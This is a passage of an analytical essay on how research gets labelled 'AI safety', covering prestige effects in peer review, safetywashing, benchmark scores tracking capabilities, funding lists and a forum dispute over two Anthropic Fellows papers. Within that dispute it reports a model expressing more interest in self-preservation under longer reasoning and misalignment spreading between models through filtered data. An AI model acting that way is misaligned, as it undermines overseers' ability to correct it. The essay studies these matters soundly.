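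Credit can also go to a laboratory. Another laureate described looking at a paper by unfamiliar authors, noticing the senior scientist thanked at the end, and remembering only that it "came out of Greene's lab". This is close to safety by association, in which readers remember that a paper came out of a safety team. Merton also saw a benefit in the effect, because a famous name helped people decide what to read. By one estimate, a chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. The evidence is testimony from a small elite, but Merton thought it more believable because the laureates were describing an injustice that benefited them.

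*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) measured the effect at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins and colleagues randomly split the reviewers into a single-blind group, which could see the authors' names and affiliations, and a double-blind group, which couldn't. Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each group. They used the double-blind reviews to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether the authors' fame or affiliation predicted a favourable single-blind review after controlling for quality.

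When single-blind reviewers could see that a paper had a famous author, meaning one with at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 papers overall, the odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high. The odds were 1.58 times as high for a top-50 university and 2.10 times as high for Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. If a single-blind reviewer had a 30% chance of recommending a paper by unknown authors, the chance for a paper of the same estimated quality would be about 41% with a famous author and about 47% with an author from one of the four companies.

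These figures may be too high. The quality scores from two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so the estimates of quality were rough. If famous authors do write better papers on average, the estimates would miss some of that difference, and it would look like an effect of fame. The reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see names favoured papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups may have reviewed the same paper for different reasons. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge this selection problem, and *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the design and methods.

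*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by using a single manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute and had kept the paper off the internet. A finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review it, and 534 sent in reports. In the three conditions that matter most here, the invitation named no author, so nobody could agree to review the paper because of who wrote it. The manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

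| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Accept or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

These differences are very large, given that the reviewers had the whole manuscript. Huber and colleagues thought favouritism was unlikely, because few reviewers would have known Smith personally and the reports were anonymous. They suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author improves reviewers' opinion of everything in the paper. However, the study tested only one manuscript and one pair of names in one field, and few laureates are as well known to their reviewers as Smith. The harm to Inoua was also smaller in a more ordinary setting, where the invitation to review already gave Inoua's name. The researchers who accepted that invitation were more lenient, and the difference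 from fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

Some evidence comes from machine learning itself. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examines 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a leading conference that began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the change. Because the paper compares different years, other changes in the fast-growing conference might account for part of the drop.

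The results are mixed. In the largest earlier experiment, as Tomkins and colleagues describe it, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the very best and very worst institutions did about equally well under either system, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were. *The present and future of peer review* concludes that such biases depend heavily on context.

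### From verdicts on quality to safety labels

All these experiments measure whether reviewers think a paper is good. Godfathering concerns whether they think it belongs to a field, and there are reasons to expect an author's name to matter less for that. Quality is a matter of degree and reviewers often disagree about it, so Smith's name could make a weak finance paper look strong. A paper's topic is usually clear from the abstract, so a name should have less influence on how reviewers classify it.

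On the other hand, peer reviewers are supposed to read the paper, while many people who apply the safety label read only a title, a team name and perhaps an abstract, so the name influences them more. Names can also matter more when the label depends on motive.

Smith's advantage came from general eminence, whereas godfathering depends on a reputation for safety research. If a celebrated physicist with no interest in AI risk wrote a paper on mathematical reasoning, readers might think it brilliant, but they would have no reason to call it safety research. The peer-review experiments can't separate the effect of eminence from that of association with a topic, because their purpose didn't require it.

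Two results come closer to the question. Huber and colleagues also asked reviewers whether the manuscript was suitable for the journal and whether the subject was worth investigating. Both ratings were significantly higher when Smith's name appeared than when no name did, but Inoua's name made no significant difference to either. Suitability for a finance journal depends partly on topic, though a reviewer could also take the question to mean "good enough for this journal". The other result is from a trial with 347 English clinicians, which *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* cites. The clinicians rated an abstract slightly more relevant when the researchers changed its apparent source from a low-income country to a high-income one. So the source of research can affect judgements about more than its quality.

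Authors' names therefore probably have some effect on the safety label, mostly in borderline cases where the text leaves doubt. Nothing in this research justifies assuming an effect nearly as large as Smith's.

### When a name is good evidence

A defender of current practice could accept all of this and still argue that authors' names carry useful information about more than motive. A safety team is more likely than a product team to follow a training method with a study of how it fails, and a group whose earlier safety work held up deserves some trust. Tomkins and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that peer reviewers who see authors' names might be using prior information to make better judgements overall.

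This reply accepts that the same work would get a different label under other names. What it rejects is the last step, from "the name made a difference" to "the judgement is not scientific". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when the reply works. For a reader who wants to know whether a paper had a safety aim:

odds after seeing the name = odds from the text alone × P(name | safety aim, text) / P(name | no safety aim, text)

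The fraction is the probability that a paper with this text would carry such a name if the authors had a safety aim, divided by the probability if they didn't. As an invented example, suppose the text alone suggests a 25% chance of a safety aim, or odds of 1 to 3. If papers like this are six times as likely to come from a safety team when they have a safety aim as when they don't, the team's name raises the odds to 6 to 3, or 67%. A reader who ignored the name would be ignoring good evidence.

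If the reader only wants to know the topic, the fraction should be very close to 1, because the text already answers the question and the authors' names shouldn't change the answer. For the effect test, names help with forecasts because they are some evidence of what the authors will do next and who will take up the work. Names become less useful as results come in. Five years after a paper appears, anyone can look up whether the promised follow-up happened, and the authors' reputation at the time hardly matters.

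The reply becomes circular when the reputation itself consists of safety labels. A researcher might have ten papers on making models better at mathematics, which people count as safety research because a safety team released them. A reader who concludes from this record that the researcher's eleventh paper is probably safety research too has no independent evidence for that conclusion. One way to check for this problem is to set aside every item that counts as safety research only because of its source. The inference still has some support if the researcher also found a dangerous flaw that developers then fixed, or dropped a profitable project because it seemed unsafe.

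Team names have a similar weakness. A company can move an engineer from a product team to a safety team without changing the engineer's work. If the label also brings money or good publicity, people have a reason to seek a safety affiliation, which makes it weaker evidence of what they are trying to do.

Even a sound inference can disadvantage outsiders, because their papers will look less likely to have had a safety aim. An outsider may then miss the grant or job that would have created a track record, leaving the next reader with even less evidence. Merton's laureates described much the same pattern with credit. A funder can partly correct for this by asking unknown applicants what they plan to do next. This takes little effort and replaces a guess about their motives with a commitment the funder can check later.

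The defence is much weaker for whole areas of research. An area doesn't have a motive, and after a few years it has a public record of results that people can examine. If scalable oversight is safety research, that should be because of what its methods let supervisors do. The involvement of respected people at two companies is little more than a reason for an outsider to take a look.

The conclusion in *Safetywashing* also makes "sociological" and "scientific" sound like alternatives. Scientists regularly rely on colleagues' reputations, often rightly, because nobody can check everything. A label becomes unscientific when no fact about the work could lead people to drop it. Some safety labels may be unscientific in this sense, but evidence that reputation played a part isn't enough to show that they are.

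### The author-swap test

A direct test of godfathering would show people the same paper under different authors' names and ask whether it is AI safety research. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) describes a design that could be adapted for this, although its reviewers are language models and they judge quality. Each prompt contains a paper's title, its full text, and an invented author with an affiliation. The paper stays the same while the affiliation varies among eight top-ranked and eight lower-ranked institutions.

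To test safety labels, researchers would need different comparisons. Each paper should appear without names, under a team known for safety, under an equally eminent team known for something else, and under unknown authors. Comparing the two eminent teams isolates the association with safety, because general prestige is the same for both. Half the copies should include a paragraph about future risks and half should leave it out, since "one reframing and a new author list" mixes the two changes together. If p is the share of readers who call a paper safety research, then

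godfathering effect = p(safety team, same text) − p(equally eminent other team, same text)

and the framing effect is the difference in p between copies with and without the paragraph, under the same names. If the godfathering effect appears only when the paragraph is missing, readers are probably using names to fill a gap in the text. If it persists when the paper states its aims clearly, that would be more troubling.

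Most of the papers should be borderline, with a few obvious cases of safety and capabilities research to check that readers are paying attention. Readers also need a common definition, because differences like the one between *Whose Safety?* and Roytburg and Miller's classification could easily hide the effect of names. Asking about topic, motive and likely effect separately is probably the best way to tell bias from sensible inference in a single experiment, since a name should hardly change the answer about topic but may reasonably change the one about motive. Checking whether the inference about motive is accurate would take longer, because someone would have to see what the teams went on to do.

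The study would need about 385 independent judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of readers who apply the label, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 70% would take only about 90. Noise in the judgements is a concern. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, in which single-blind and double-blind review agreed on only 40% of the top-rated papers. Part of that disagreement was noise.

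The other difficulty is deception. Tomkins and colleagues decided not to lie to anyone in their experiment, which rules out putting a false name on a paper. Huber and colleagues avoided false names by taking a paper that two people had written and showing only one of their names. The same method could work with an unpublished paper by a well-known safety researcher and an equally eminent collaborator from another field. The paper would have to stay offline until the experiment ended, which is a lot to ask in a field where people post their work as soon as they can.

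Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is Steinhardt's comparison of AugMix with the robustness benchmark, but those are two different papers. A version with language models as readers would cost little to run, and would be useful in itself because people now use models to sort papers. There is reason to expect some effect. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), showing a language model the authors' identities reduced its recommendations to reject identical manuscripts by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate. But a model's answers wouldn't show how grantmakers and conference reviewers behave, so the experiment would still need human readers, preferably people who apply the label as part of their jobs.

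## Publicity and funding as reasons to use the label

A reader who trusts a famous name can label a paper as safety research even if no one has misled them. Companies and grant applicants can gain publicity or funding when others accept the label, so they have a reason to apply it too broadly. People usually call this safetywashing, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

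Adam Scholl proposed the word in July 2022 in a short LessWrong post titled *Safetywashing*, the same title as the 2024 paper. Scholl modelled it on greenwashing, in which companies present themselves or their products as better for the environment than they are. The oil company Chevron, for example, owned a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. By Scholl's account, Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it.

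Scholl expected the same thing to happen with alignment as it attracted more money and attention, and thought this had already begun. A new company planned to train models to operate other software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl suspected that the project would do more harm than good, but admitted having read only the company's website. The word may be older, since a commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

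Scholl pointed out that greenwashing can do some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably save a little water, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care. In this sense of the word, a useful project can still be safetywashed, because the fault is in the exaggeration. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists some of the tactics, such as concentrating on a convenient kind of safety or confusing safety with other things people want from AI.

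In the 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues made the word depend on what a technique does. They apply it when people mistake a technique for safety research although it doesn't improve safety more than it improves other properties. This is a different test. Suppose a company has a method that slightly reduces harmful answers and does nothing else, and advertises it as having made its chatbot safe. Scholl would call that safetywashing, but by the 2024 definition it isn't, because the method really does favour safety. OpenAI's process supervision is closer to the opposite case. It fits the 2024 definition if its main effect is better mathematics, even if its researchers sincerely believed in the alignment benefit. (Whether safetywashing requires an intention to mislead is a dispute of its own.)

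Ren and colleagues give three causes of safetywashing. A company may advertise a capability gain as a safety gain, a researcher may describe a project as safety work to win a grant, and a reader may assume that a paper is safety research because of who released it. Each cause needs a different remedy. Hiding authors' names would help the reader but would do nothing about the company's advertisement. The useful question there is how much of the improvement came from making the model bigger. A grantmaker can ask an applicant what the project would look like if it had nothing to do with safety.

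### How a larger model can look like a safer one

A company that trains a larger model on more data usually gets higher scores on most tests. If a safety benchmark mainly measures general capabilities, the model's score on it rises too, even if nobody has worked on safety. The company can then truthfully report that its new model does better on a safety benchmark.

The rise also has to be big enough to advertise. A commenter made this point under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanied the 2024 paper, and one of the paper's co-authors agreed. If all models get nearly the same score, a marketing department has little use for a close correlation with capabilities.

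The paper's example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Suppose a passage describes an old man and a young man in a phone shop, and the question is which of them couldn't use a phone. The ambiguous version leaves this out, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds that the young man had to ask the staff for help, so the model mainly has to read the passage correctly.

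Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, scores on BBQ's disambiguated questions had a 76.8% correlation with general capabilities, higher than the 67.5% average among capabilities benchmarks. For the ambiguous questions the correlation was −37.3%, so more capable models tended to do somewhat worse. BBQ's creators had presented the disambiguated questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nevertheless treated the disambiguated questions as a safety metric in its Gemma report, and reported higher performance as if it were relevant.

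Google's *Model Page* (2024) for Gemma 2, the next generation, shows the same pattern across three model sizes. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge, and "2B" means two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Benchmark | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 69.3 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 83.2 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

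The MMLU scores are for the base models, and the BBQ scores are for the versions trained to follow instructions. A company that published only the disambiguated BBQ scores could present the largest model as clearly the least biased, though the middle-sized model looks least biased on the ambiguous scores.

Google published both sets of scores under the heading "Ethics and Safety", along with a toxicity measure that got slightly worse with model size, and did not say that the largest model was the safest. The page is therefore not a misleading advertisement, though it shows how easily someone could write one. The disambiguated questions also have some value as a test of bias. A model that still blames the old man is following a stereotype instead of the passage, which could do real harm if the passage were a job application. However, the total score doesn't separate this mistake from ordinary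 misreading.

Comparing only models of the same size would remove much of the problem. Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions last, because people ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular, and BBQ is a fair example.

More recently, the more common problem may be that companies report nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. Companies can also publicize safety without using a benchmark. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, finds that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public in ways that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Scholl's definition covers these reassurances, but the 2024 definition doesn't because they involve no technique.

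### What companies allow their researchers to publish

Publicity also affects which safety papers get published. According to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. Communications staff worried about papers that might alarm the public or help a competitor.

The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review as an "enormous apparatus" said it also influenced which projects people took on. Someone who expects a paper to be blocked has little reason to spend months on it. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for talking about its downsides. If this is right, OpenAI's published safety papers are skewed towards good news, and outsiders can't see what was blocked or never started.

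These accounts are anonymous and come from one company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) offers some broader evidence of a change. It found signs that five leading companies and six American universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. That fall might reflect secrecy, but DeepMind had also taken over Google's main commercial models, which may have left its researchers less time to write papers.

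Transformer uses "safety-washing" in yet another sense. Company leaders openly warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then say that their own company is doing the research to build a safe version and must get there before less responsible people do. On this account, the safety research serves as a reason to build the dangerous technology quickly. This can work even if every paper is correctly labelled and the research is excellent. The leaders may also believe what they say, and Transformer offers little evidence that they don't.

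### How a funder's list becomes a definition

A funder's call for proposals usually starts as a practical list of the problems its staff have money for. Applicants then describe their projects in the list's terms, and papers from the funded projects become the examples that students and other funders think of when they hear "AI safety". After a few rounds of funding, people may use the list to decide what belongs in the field.

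The funder Open Philanthropy had a small influence on how *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted safety papers. Delaney and colleagues wanted neutral categories and built them from existing research agendas and surveys, including a 2022 Open Philanthropy document. They also drew on several academic surveys and consulted independent experts, so the funder was one influence among many. Strauss and colleagues later used the resulting dataset as one of the sources for their own.

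The wording of a programme makes a big difference to what it admits. The Future of Life Institute describes several that were open in 2026:

- Google DeepMind's AI Safety Research Fund gives priority to scalable oversight, tests for dangerous capabilities, alignment of the most advanced models, mechanistic interpretability and robust safety guarantees.
- The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, pays for independent alignment research. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it in February 2026, for work on reducing "safety and security risks from misaligned AI".
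- OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers credits for using its models to people who study responsible deployment and the effects of AI on society.

Going by these descriptions alone, four imaginary projects would probably do as follows:

| Project | DeepMind's fund | Alignment Project | OpenAI's credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding each correct step in a model's mathematics | Yes, as scalable oversight | Yes, if the application explains how it reduces misalignment | Unlikely |
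| Testing whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon | Yes | Unlikely, because the danger is a malicious user | Possibly |
| Measuring bias in hiring software | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Studying people who become dependent on a chatbot | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |

The size of a grant matters as much as the wording of the programme. The Future of Life Institute puts DeepMind's fund at $5 million to $15 million a year, while OpenAI gives at most $1,000 in credits per application. The DeepMind figure comes from an outside directory of grants and may not be reliable. A researcher who studies dependence on chatbots can therefore find a programme that fits, but not one that pays a salary. Anthropic also gives out credits, usually $1,000, for safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority, so the company decides which topics qualify.

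The mathematics project is again process supervision, and it matches DeepMind's list only if the applicant calls it scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues worry that incentives like this produce a lot of research that claims to address safety but makes no real difference to it. They don't identify a grant that was awarded because of such a label, though this has probably happened.

Asking applicants for more detail might not help. In a comment under Scholl's post, Dan Hendrycks recommended a questionnaire for researchers who say their work reduces existential risk. Another forum user objected that almost any AI paper helps in some unusual case, so a questionnaire would mostly get researchers to talk about safety more.

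### Which safety papers companies publish

A company's safety researchers don't have to apply for outside grants, but they depend on what their employer wants. Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who worked there, and it had to be relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, reading further if unsure.

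They found 80 papers. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, 19 about mechanistic interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Power-seeking and honesty had three papers each. Two were about unlearning, which makes a model deliberately worse at dangerous tasks, and two about safety by design, which aims for guarantees such as mathematical proofs. Only one was about model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers build to show deception or other bad behaviour so they can test remedies. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or about controlling a model that might already be misaligned.

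The largest category includes RLHF, which has obvious commercial value, so Riedel and Deibel's rule would probably exclude many of these papers.

Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that companies had little reason to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems or safety by design, so these areas might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities supported them. Their figures cover only published papers. Companies may do more research on robustness in particular than the figures show, because publishing a defence can help people get around it.

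Newer counts exist, but they use different rules.

| Count | Papers | Companies | Period | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | January 2022 to July 2024 | Work towards AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks |
| Strauss and colleagues | 383 | The same three, Meta and Microsoft | January 2020 to March 2025 | Work on reducing harm or making models more reliable, before or after release |
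| Future of Life Institute | 127 | Nine companies | January 2023 to May 2026 | Work plausibly helpful against large-scale risks, but not papers focused on capabilities or hallucinations |

The largest count covers a longer period and more companies, which explains part of the difference, but the definitions matter too. A paper on hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) can't qualify for the Future of Life Institute's list, but Strauss and colleagues treat hallucinations as a serious risk that companies neglect. By their figures, only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with hallucinations or other high-risk topics such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use.

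The Future of Life Institute's list has 22 papers from 2023, 34 from 2024, 38 from 2025 and 20 from the first five months of 2026 for the three companies that Delaney and colleagues studied. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic went from 7 papers to 20, which accounts for most of the growth, while Google DeepMind went from 13 to 9. Meta has 9 papers on the whole list, Alibaba has 4, and the other four companies have none.

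The institute treats publications as a sign of how much a company invests in safety, and the panel saw the publication counts before grading, which gives companies another reason to want the label. Excluding papers focused on capabilities limits how far a company could raise its count by relabelling, although someone still has to decide which papers those are. Each paper counts equally, whether two people wrote it or fifty.

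### Enthusiasm and neglect

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the people behind the 2024 paper, warns that without clear intellectual standards, the field's priorities will depend on "random social accidents", such as which projects a popular person supports or a grantmaker is "excited about". The post recommends that safety researchers work on problems that will persist as models become more capable and leave the rest to capabilities researchers. It argues that this is urgent because, if AI starts to automate AI research, there may be little computing power for safety, and it would be a mistake to spend it on making models more intelligent.

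Hendrycks has complained most directly about mechanistic interpretability. Transformer quotes Hendrycks calling the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributing it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and "associated grantmakers". The 2024 count gives this explanation some support, because Anthropic had written 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought that the company's values and history might explain its interest better than commercial incentives. But a company's enthusiasm isn't evidence that the research is bad, and the company might have recognised a promising subject early. Popular subjects can also lose backing. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

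Grantmakers can also fund neglected research, and Delaney and colleagues carried out their study partly to help them do so. If companies will pay for research on human feedback anyway, a foundation that funds more of it may be wasting its money, while a grant for work on interactions between AI systems could make a large difference. Delaney and colleagues also recommend outside funding for safety evaluations, which companies already work on, because a company has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass.

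Somebody still has to judge whether a neglected subject deserves funding, since some are neglected because they lead nowhere. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that a count of papers can't settle this. A grantmaker's excitement about an unfashionable idea may be the only reason anyone tries it. The two sides agree more than they seem to, because the advice to avoid problems that will shrink as models improve is also advice to fund what companies won't fix on their own. They differ mainly on whether benchmark scores or the judgment of experienced people is the better way to find those problems.

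Forecasts of neglect can be wrong too. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies' incentives to work on model organisms to grow much. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, model organisms were among the listed subjects of Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers and of the MATS projects run by staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A funder who moved into the area in 2024 might have duplicated work companies were about to do, or helped persuade them it was worth doing.

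### Government institutes that dropped the word

The label can also become a disadvantage. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments were presenting AI mainly as a source of economic growth and national strength, and "safety" had come to suggest regulation or, to some American politicians, censorship.

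Some of the stated aims changed with the names. The British government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Commerce Department said its centre would concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would be the AI industry's main contact in government.

Much of the technical work continued after the two institutes were renamed. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues described the British institute as developing safety evaluations and running them on leading companies' models, and the American one as trying to improve the science behind such tests. Testing for dangerous capabilities remained central to both under their new names. The renamed British institute also created the Alignment Project, which almost anyone would call safety research. The American centre still had a head of safety, Paul Christiano.

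If AI safety means preventing catastrophe, the British institute does much the same work under another name. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini count every kind of harm from AI, and by their definition the institute gave up part of the subject when it set bias aside.

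## A dispute over two Anthropic Fellows papers

In August 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, encouraged LessWrong readers to apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program. He described it as a safety-focused mentorship programme and probably Anthropic's main source of recruits for safety jobs. A commenter named Joseph replied that two papers from the latest round were quite clearly not primarily about AI safety, and advised applicants to make sure they wouldn't end up on a project like that. In the long argument that followed, people debated whether the papers should be labelled AI safety research, and then what a wrong label would imply about the researchers, but nobody disputed the experimental results.

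### What the two papers did

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looks for tasks where models give worse answers when they write out longer reasoning first. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, and developers usually expect more of it to help. Existing tests were of little use in this search because models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic however long they reasoned, and longer reasoning caused little decline even on tasks that larger models are known to do worse on.

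The researchers built five main tasks of their own, including counting questions padded with irrelevant details, predictions of students' grades and logic puzzles. One counting question says that a person has an apple and an orange, adds a useless probability about their varieties, and then asks how many fruits there are. A decline counted only if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap (for numerical predictions, the typical error had to rise by more than 0.05). Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions but relied too much on how a problem was framed.

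The researchers also ran 15 safety-relevant tasks from an earlier collection, which test for traits such as a wish to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a way to train a model without any labels from people, called internal coherence maximization (ICM). Suppose a model has to judge thousands of solutions to mathematical problems, and nobody has marked them. ICM looks for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole, using this score:

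score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is a solution, yᵢ is its label ("correct" or "incorrect"), P is the probability the model gives that label, and α sets how much the first part counts. The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others, a property called mutual predictability. It would be a contradiction to label two solutions to the same problem "correct" when they give different answers.

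The version for large datasets works in rounds:

1. The model labels every example, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions.
2. The algorithm splits the examples at random into groups, keeping together any that could contradict each other.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the other groups, has that copy relabel the group, and resolves contradictions again.
4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them and starts another round.

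On tests of mathematics, common misconceptions and following instructions, training with ICM matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowd workers' labels. The researchers also used ICM to help train a Claude-based assistant, which did better than a version trained with human supervision. They said they did the project because people can't reliably supervise models with superhuman abilities, the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve.

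### Joseph's case against the label

Joseph discussed the inverse scaling paper in only a few sentences. It has a section on alignment, which includes the result on self-preservation, but most of the paper is about other things. Fifteen of its 20 tasks are relevant to safety, but the five main tasks get most of the attention. Those five arguably count too, because the researchers deliberately searched for conditions that make models fail, which is close to the evidence Navaie wants from alignment research. Such failures could also harm people, for example if a model that checks prescriptions gets worse when it thinks for longer.

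The case against the elicitation paper was longer. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which needs a signal of when the model has done well. Joseph thought a method that produces this signal without labels was one of the most capability-improving things anyone could research. According to the paper's abstract, the method "can improve the training of frontier LMs".

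Joseph then considered two arguments for calling the paper safety research. The first was that ICM makes models more truthful, helpful and harmless. The evidence for truthfulness is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gets questions right when many people believe a wrong answer. A model can do well on it by knowing more, without being more honest. The evidence for helpfulness and harmlessness is Alpaca, a dataset of mostly innocuous requests. In Joseph's example, somebody asks for a medium-difficulty sudoku puzzle. One response claims to have attached a puzzle, and the other describes how such puzzles work.

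Joseph was right that this example doesn't test harmlessness. It does relate to honesty, because one response claims to attach a puzzle but doesn't include one. A model that learned to prefer the other response might learn not to claim work it hasn't done, or it might only learn which response is more useful.

The second argument was that ICM is a form of scalable oversight. Joseph replied that scalable oversight should reliably pass people's values on to a more powerful system, while ICM only makes a model's answers consistent with one another, and many different sets of values are consistent. For example, a model that labelled every answer by whether it flattered the user could be fully consistent. Joseph added that if ICM counts as safety research, any method in which AI helps train better AI might count too.

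Another commenter described a way ICM could still help with safety. Developers can train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless on easy tasks, where people can check the answers, but it may not then behave well on hard ones. Reliable labels for hard tasks are too expensive, so developers will use unreliable ones. Training on these produces most of the capability but also teaches the model to exploit the labellers' mistakes. If ICM produces the same capability without those mistakes, and the model extends its good behaviour from easy tasks to hard ones in the most natural way, developers would not need the unreliable labels.

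This is a much better argument than pointing to TruthfulQA, because it explains why a capability gain from ICM might be safer than the same gain from ordinary training. But it assumes that good behaviour really is the most natural extension of the easy examples, and that ICM finds that extension. The commenter called both assumptions sketchy. The experiments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compare ICM's accuracy with that of other training methods, so they offer little evidence for either assumption.

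### One paper in six

Thomas, the first to defend the programme, did not contest Joseph's classification. He said it would be fine if about one project in six was not primarily about safety and another one in six was dual-use, serving both safety and capabilities. A later comment defending the programme put the share of papers aimed at safety at no less than four in six, and more plausibly about 5.25 in six, with the disputed papers given partial credit.

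One of Thomas's reasons was that a few research projects produce most of the value, so a programme shouldn't be judged by its average paper. Hubinger's example of such a project was one on subliminal learning. As Anthropic describes it, a "teacher" model that loves owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers starts to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread in the same way, even through heavily filtered data, provided both models share the same base model. No one in the thread questioned whether the project was safety research.

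Thomas also pointed out that projects can drift from their original aims. Researchers had studied inverse scaling for years, starting at the non-profit FAR AI, and Thomas considered it strongly related to safety. Fellows who spent months on it and found something interesting but less relevant to safety would have no paper to show for their work if they couldn't publish, and the safety findings would go unpublished too. This is a good reason to publish the paper, but Joseph had objected to how Anthropic described the programme, and a fellow can publish a paper without calling it safety research.

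Thomas's remaining argument was that capabilities research gets about 30 times as much investment as safety research, so a little extra from a fellowship hardly matters. Suppose safety gets 1 unit of effort and capabilities get 30. If a sixth of the safety effort goes to capabilities instead, capabilities effort rises by about 0.6%, but safety effort falls by 17%. On these numbers, the lost safety work is a bigger concern than the speedup of AI. The argument also assumes that the diverted effort is about as productive as other capabilities work, which may not be true of a new training method that any company can copy.

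Joseph answered that applicants should know the ratio in advance, since they might face an awkward decision about whether to refuse a project, and wondered how much choice they had. According to Anthropic, mentors pitch projects and fellows choose among them, so a fellow can avoid a project that looks like capabilities work. This helps less if the project shifts towards capabilities later. By September 2026 the programme also had separate tracks for AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi's *apply today anthropic fellows program* (2026), so fellows who join the performance track can expect to work on performance.

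These fractions come from one round of one programme. Even if the six papers were a random sample of the programme's work, one in six would be compatible with a long-run share anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. A former MATS participant remembered several projects there that were "just capabilities", but thought the proportion was surely below one in six and didn't know whether the projects had led to papers. The commenter suggested classifying all of MATS's published work to find out.

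The thread doesn't show how common such cases are in the field, because Joseph chose the papers and the commenters chose to take part. It also doesn't show how many readers had accepted the label before Joseph objected, or how many changed their minds afterwards. It does show that safety by association has limits, at least on a forum where many readers know the field well, since a safety programme's name didn't stop people there from challenging its papers.

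### Whether safetywashing needs intent

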